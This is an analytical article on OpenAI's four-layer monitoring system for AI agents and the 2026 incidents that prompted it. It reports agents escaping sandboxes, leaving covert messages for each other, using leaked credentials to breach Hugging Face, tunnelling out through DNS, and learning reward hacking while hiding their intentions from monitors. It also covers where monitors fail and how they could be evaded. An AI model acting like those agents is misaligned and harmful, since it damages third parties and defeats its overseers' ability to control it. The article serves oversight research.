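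OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, agents in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The problem was that OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests, though it was doing so in many training runs and in most internal coding work. Many of the agents were stuck on tasks from a very difficult test called ExploitGym and went looking for the answers. They left messages for one another on a server meant for software packages, shared login credentials they had found online, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

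The company also had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Alarms help only if people act on them, so the new system includes rules for how people respond as well as better detection.

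### From probes to people

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave a first outline of the system. A post of 29 October added detail, which Diario TI (2026) and NDTV Profit summarise. The system is a cascade with four layers, followed by human responders:

- Layer 0, probes: These read the activations at every token the model generates. OpenAI tunes them for a high detection rate and accepts many false alarms. It also sends a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag to the next layer.
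- Layer 1, reviewing model: A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
- Layer 2, investigating agent: This agent can read the full history of the session, including parts that no longer fit in the monitored agent's context, and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that need a response. Another looks for behaviour that alignment researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.
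- Layer 3, check against logs: For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents before it decides whether to alert a person. Where this layer does not apply, the security investigator can raise the alert directly.

Layer 3 can catch an agent that gives a false account of its actions, but only if the agent has not altered the logs. In July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's guidelines, published on 29 September, therefore recommend storing transcripts where nobody can change them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

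A numerical example shows why so many layers are necessary. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000,000 agent turns involve a serious violation. The probes detect 95% of violations and wrongly flag 20% of harmless turns. The reviewing model detects 90% of the violations that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns. The investigator also detects 90% of the violations that reach it, but wrongly flags 2% of harmless turns. These rates are invented, except for the 5% sample.

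| Stage | Violations left | Harmless turns left |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 20 | 999,980 |
| Sent to the reviewing model | 19 | 239,995 |
| Flagged by the reviewing model | 17 | 2,400 |
| Confirmed by the investigator | 15 | 48 |

The layers together clear more than 99.99% of harmless turns, but about three quarters of the alerts that reach a person are still false. The layers also miss a quarter of the violations, mostly at stages after the probes.

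The order of the layers limits what probes can add. Probes would be most useful for revealing intentions that the model does not write down. But the reviewing model bases its verdict on the conversation, the reasoning and the tool calls, so it may dismiss the probe's alarm if the text looks innocent. Probes therefore mainly save computation in a cascade where each layer can overrule the one before. Anthropic's misuse filter partly avoids this problem by adding the probe's score to the classifier's.

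### What the 5% sample measures

OpenAI reviews some unflagged traffic because it is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. A random sample can include misalignment that the probes have not learned to detect.

Suppose the probes flag 10% of 1,000,000 turns. The 5% sample then contains 45,000 of the remaining 900,000. If the later layers find 9 violations in the sample, the estimated number among all unflagged turns is

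9 / 0.05 = 180

If they also find 820 violations among the flagged turns, the probes' estimated detection rate is

820 / (820 + 180) = 82%

The estimate depends on just nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 91%. If the behaviour is very rare, the sample may include none of the violations the probes missed. With 20 missed violations, the chance of this is 36% (0.95²⁰ = 0.36).

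OpenAI has not published detection rates. An estimate like this would also omit any violation that the later monitoring layers fail to recognise, such as one where a model hides its intentions from both the probes and the reviewing model.

The sample adds very little as a safeguard. If the probes catch 82% of violations, reviewing 5% of the traffic they don't flag raises the total to 82.9% at most. The sample also sets a minimum cost for review, because the reviewing model has to read at least 5% of all traffic however precise the probes become.

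### Where the probes are not used

In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, the requirement covered every use of tools. By late October, monitoring covered all reinforcement learning runs, tests and tool environments for models at least as capable as Astra, and most work with models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. It also covered all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools.

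NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. Diario TI does not mention this exception, and OpenAI's August post presented the probes as the first stage of the whole system. The review schedule supports NDTV Profit's report. In these two kinds of work, the reviewing model checks the agent at the end of every turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space, so a probe would have nothing to filter. OpenAI may have changed the design after August, or its first description may have been simplified.

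NDTV Profit attributes the exception to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean two things. The probes may raise so many false alarms over the tokens of a long turn that using them would save little. Or, if "sensitivity" is meant in its statistical sense, the detection rate, OpenAI may consider that rate too low or too uncertain for its most important work. In either case, OpenAI does not rely on probes to decide what to review in these runs.

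The rules for alerting people also differ by type of work:

| Work | Probe layer | When alerts can page someone |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Skipped | At any hour |
| Internal Codex use | Skipped | Paging is off |
| Other monitored internal work | Used | Working hours |

OpenAI limits paging because false alarms are too frequent to keep it on around the clock everywhere. If the reports are right, every alert that can page someone at night starts with the reviewing model, not with a probe. Codex has a different weakness, which is that a serious finding does not page anyone, even though its traffic receives a full review and its agents may have access to employees' files and tools.

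OpenAI also runs an adapted version for customers who use tools with models above its critical threshold for cybersecurity. This version can pause a conversation and let the user review what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI's staff do not routinely see these cases. For developers, the system covers tool requests made through the Responses API but not the older Chat Completions API. The monitors also have less context to examine when a customer's contract forbids OpenAI to retain their data. The Astra system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the model's own alignment as the main way to avoid harm in large-scale external use, with monitoring as an extra layer.

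### Cost and delay

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce text, rather than updating its weights. This percentage varies widely between types of work.

The 20% covers all the layers. Probes probably account for very little of it, and most presumably comes from language models that read long transcripts and investigate suspicions. The figure shows how much OpenAI is willing to spend on monitoring, but not how much the probes save. Anthropic's estimate of about 1% for its misuse filter is not comparable, because that filter does not investigate anything.

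OpenAI aims to review frontier training and internal Codex traffic at least every 30 minutes, because an agent that keeps working without ending its turn could otherwise delay the next check. When paging is on, the most urgent alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the alarm. Responders then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they must pause the work. Together, these steps can take up to 75 minutes from violation to pause, assuming the first review catches the violation.

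Some critical alerts already pause work automatically, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause work whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Once someone gives the order, a system called Control Room stops further output from research models within 35 seconds, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even for research projects without their own off switch.

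These delays are acceptable for an attack that develops over days, as the one in July did, but they are too long to stop an agent from deleting a database. OpenAI's monitors run alongside training without delaying it, so the system makes little use of a probe's ability to raise an alarm before the agent acts. Isolation has to limit the damage in the meantime, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

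### Why a flag does not change the reward

When a monitor flags an attempt during training, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data. It does this because of a result in its paper *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). Researchers penalised a model for "bad thoughts" in its reasoning, such as a plan to cheat on a coding task. Most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model stopped writing down its intentions.

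Removing flagged attempts from the training data would create a milder version of the same problem, because the model could still learn the cheating that monitors missed, as in the experiments by Wong and colleagues. Keeping every attempt avoids this filtering and lets training continue before an investigation finishes.

The drawback is that the model is still rewarded when it cheats successfully. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the network, became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July activity. Training reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the cybersecurity tests.

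OpenAI therefore tries other ways to avoid rewarding cheating. The September guidelines recommend finding and repairing tasks that models can exploit, and adjusting the automatic graders to penalise exploits. The graders should not see the model's reasoning. For example, a grader might penalise an agent for tampering with a test file, because the change is visible in the result. The agent can then avoid the penalty by leaving the file alone, but not just by writing less about its plans. It could still look for a kind of tampering that the grader doesn't detect.

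Monitoring still influences training indirectly. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI tracks flags during a run and uses them when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause it. This puts much less pressure on the model than a penalty on each attempt would. But if researchers kept modifying a run until the flags disappeared, they could still end up with a model that their monitors no longer work on. Goodfire takes the opposite approach and uses probe scores in the reward.

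### The July replay

To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from July with its current monitors switched on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, the isolated computer they were supposed to work on. In the real incident, at least another 30 hours passed before the agents breached Hugging Face, so responders would have had enough time to intervene if they had understood the alert and acted on it.

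But the replay is not an independent test, because OpenAI had used what it learned during its investigation of the incident to improve its monitors' detection of the same kinds of behaviour. Replaying the incident with those monitors resembles testing a probe on its own training data. OpenAI also ran the test itself and has published no outside confirmation of the result. The recorded agents could not react to the monitors, whereas a capable agent that knows about them might behave differently.

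The July agents also wrote unusually openly about what they were doing. One wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "potentially outside intended scope". Others described themselves as a swarm. A language model can monitor such text with little help from activations. In August, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitors could catch the incident more than a day before the breach, and did not mention probes in that claim.

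The probes may have contributed to the October replay, since the agents were taking a test and NDTV Profit doesn't list tests among the exceptions. But the random sample might have led to an alert even if the probes had flagged nothing. If there are 59 suspicious turns, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. Many agents were active for days in July, so the reviewing model would almost certainly have received some of their activity through the sample alone, though perhaps not within 30 minutes. To show what the probes added, OpenAI would have to repeat the replay without them or report which alarms they raised and when.

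Ordinary safeguards also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI found that a model's rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. The agents in July had neither. A text instruction and well-tested software can therefore do a lot to prevent such behaviour without any access to activations.

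### The September escape

The second case happened during real training. An agent found that its supposedly isolated environment still allowed queries to DNS, which looks up the numerical address for a website's name. These queries can carry small amounts of data in both directions, and the agent used them to reach a chatbot on the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation.

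Sources disagree about the date. Singh, writing for Reuters, gives 2 September, while IT之家 gives 20 September and says that the pause lasted 11 days. The later date is almost certainly right, because Singh also reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after 20 September.

This is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew in advance what the agent would do. It shows that the monitors could catch a new escape in a live system and that people responded quickly. But a single success gives no detection rate. According to Singh, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This shows that such behaviour was not limited to two incidents, but the number does not measure how many incidents the expanded system missed, because much of the activity may predate it.

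The case provides even less evidence about probes. It occurred in a frontier training run, and the design reported in October does not apply the probe layer to such runs. Probes may have raised the first alarm if the August design was still in use in September, but otherwise they played no part.

OpenAI could measure the probes' contribution with data it already has. The reviewing model checks every turn in frontier training and internal Codex use, so the company could run the probes there in shadow deployment and count how many confirmed violations and harmless turns they flag. This would give their false positive rate and their detection rate for real misbehaviour, at least for the kinds that the later layers of review recognise.

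For now, OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol. The comparison covered the language models in the later layers, not the probes. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found several ways to evade monitoring when they reviewed the system as it stood before the expansion. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of them.

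OpenAI's later posts do not report results for the probes either. *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that some failures are too rare to appear in routine traffic. In one of its examples, an agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system. If the agent misunderstood the instruction, a probe for deception would have had nothing to detect, but a check of its actions could still have caught the problem.

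### Anthropic and Google

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published a comparable account of probes that monitor for misaligned agents in training or internal use. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) notes that the filters both companies described in their January papers address misuse, and that neither paper covers problems such as a model learning to evade probes during reinforcement learning. Anthropic does examine activations for signs of misalignment before release, but it does so by auditing selected transcripts rather than screening all of an agent's work as it happens.

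The two companies may have such monitors without describing them. OpenAI published its account after a serious incident, which gave it a reason to explain its safeguards. Its disclosures show that it considered probes worth including in a monitoring system for agents, but not whether other developers have tried probes for this purpose and rejected them.

### Who can read the activations

Reading a model's activations requires access to the computers that run it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have this access for their own closed models, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model, but ordinary API customers receive text, not activations. *Rogue AI agents* calls this a structural asymmetry between the providers of closed models and everyone else. It also asks whether internal signals offer a safety benefit over simpler checks of behaviour, which customers cannot investigate for closed models.

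Providers have practical reasons not to share activations. For a model the size of GLM-5, the activations from all layers take up nearly a megabyte per token at two bytes per number, compared with a few bytes for the text. Activations could also help a competitor copy the model or an attacker find inputs that evade the probes. A provider can more easily share only the monitoring result, as OpenAI does when it sends alerts to a business customer. The customer then has to trust a probe whose training data, threshold and error rates it cannot check.

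A company without access to the main model's activations can still run that model's text through a separate open-weight model and monitor the second model's activations, as Rakuten does. This method is much less suitable for detecting the main model's intentions.

Open-weight models offer much more freedom. In a demonstration that Latent Space describes, Goodfire steered Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, by changing a feature for youth slang at several layers while the model was running. The model could still use its tools. Sarfati's *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written* describes a linear probe from Goodfire that predicts whether a coding agent is about to change a file that existed before it started work. The model is not trained to avoid editing files, since editing is normally harmless, but users often ask an agent to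 diagnose a bug without editing anything.

The probe made its prediction before the agent wrote the command, and it worked on most of the calls for which the agent had written no reasoning. It did better than every method that used the reasoning text, including a language model acting as judge. This comparison favours probes, because a monitor of the reasoning has nothing to read when the agent writes none. A monitor that reads the finished command before it runs would have far more information. The probe's main advantage is therefore that it predicts earlier, which could help a system warn the agent or ask the user for permission without delaying every command.

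In October 2026, Goodfire also introduced commercial monitors on Baseten, a platform that runs models for other companies. Because Baseten has the weights, customers can use activation monitoring without running a model themselves. Press accounts give two sets of accuracy figures for the monitors, a 94% detection rate with an 8.7% false positive rate and a 93% detection rate with a 5.5% false positive rate. Both could be correct if they refer to different thresholds.

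The difference in false alarms matters more to a customer than the one-point difference in detection, because cutting the false-alarm rate from 8.7% to 5.5% would remove more than a third of false alarms. But if one case in 1,000 involved the misbehaviour, fewer than 2% of alarms would be genuine at either pair of detection and false-alarm rates. If the rates apply to single steps and errors are independent, a 5.5% false-alarm rate means a 43% chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless ten-step task. A customer would therefore need a second check, as OpenAI does, and would have to measure the monitor's error rates on its own agents' work.
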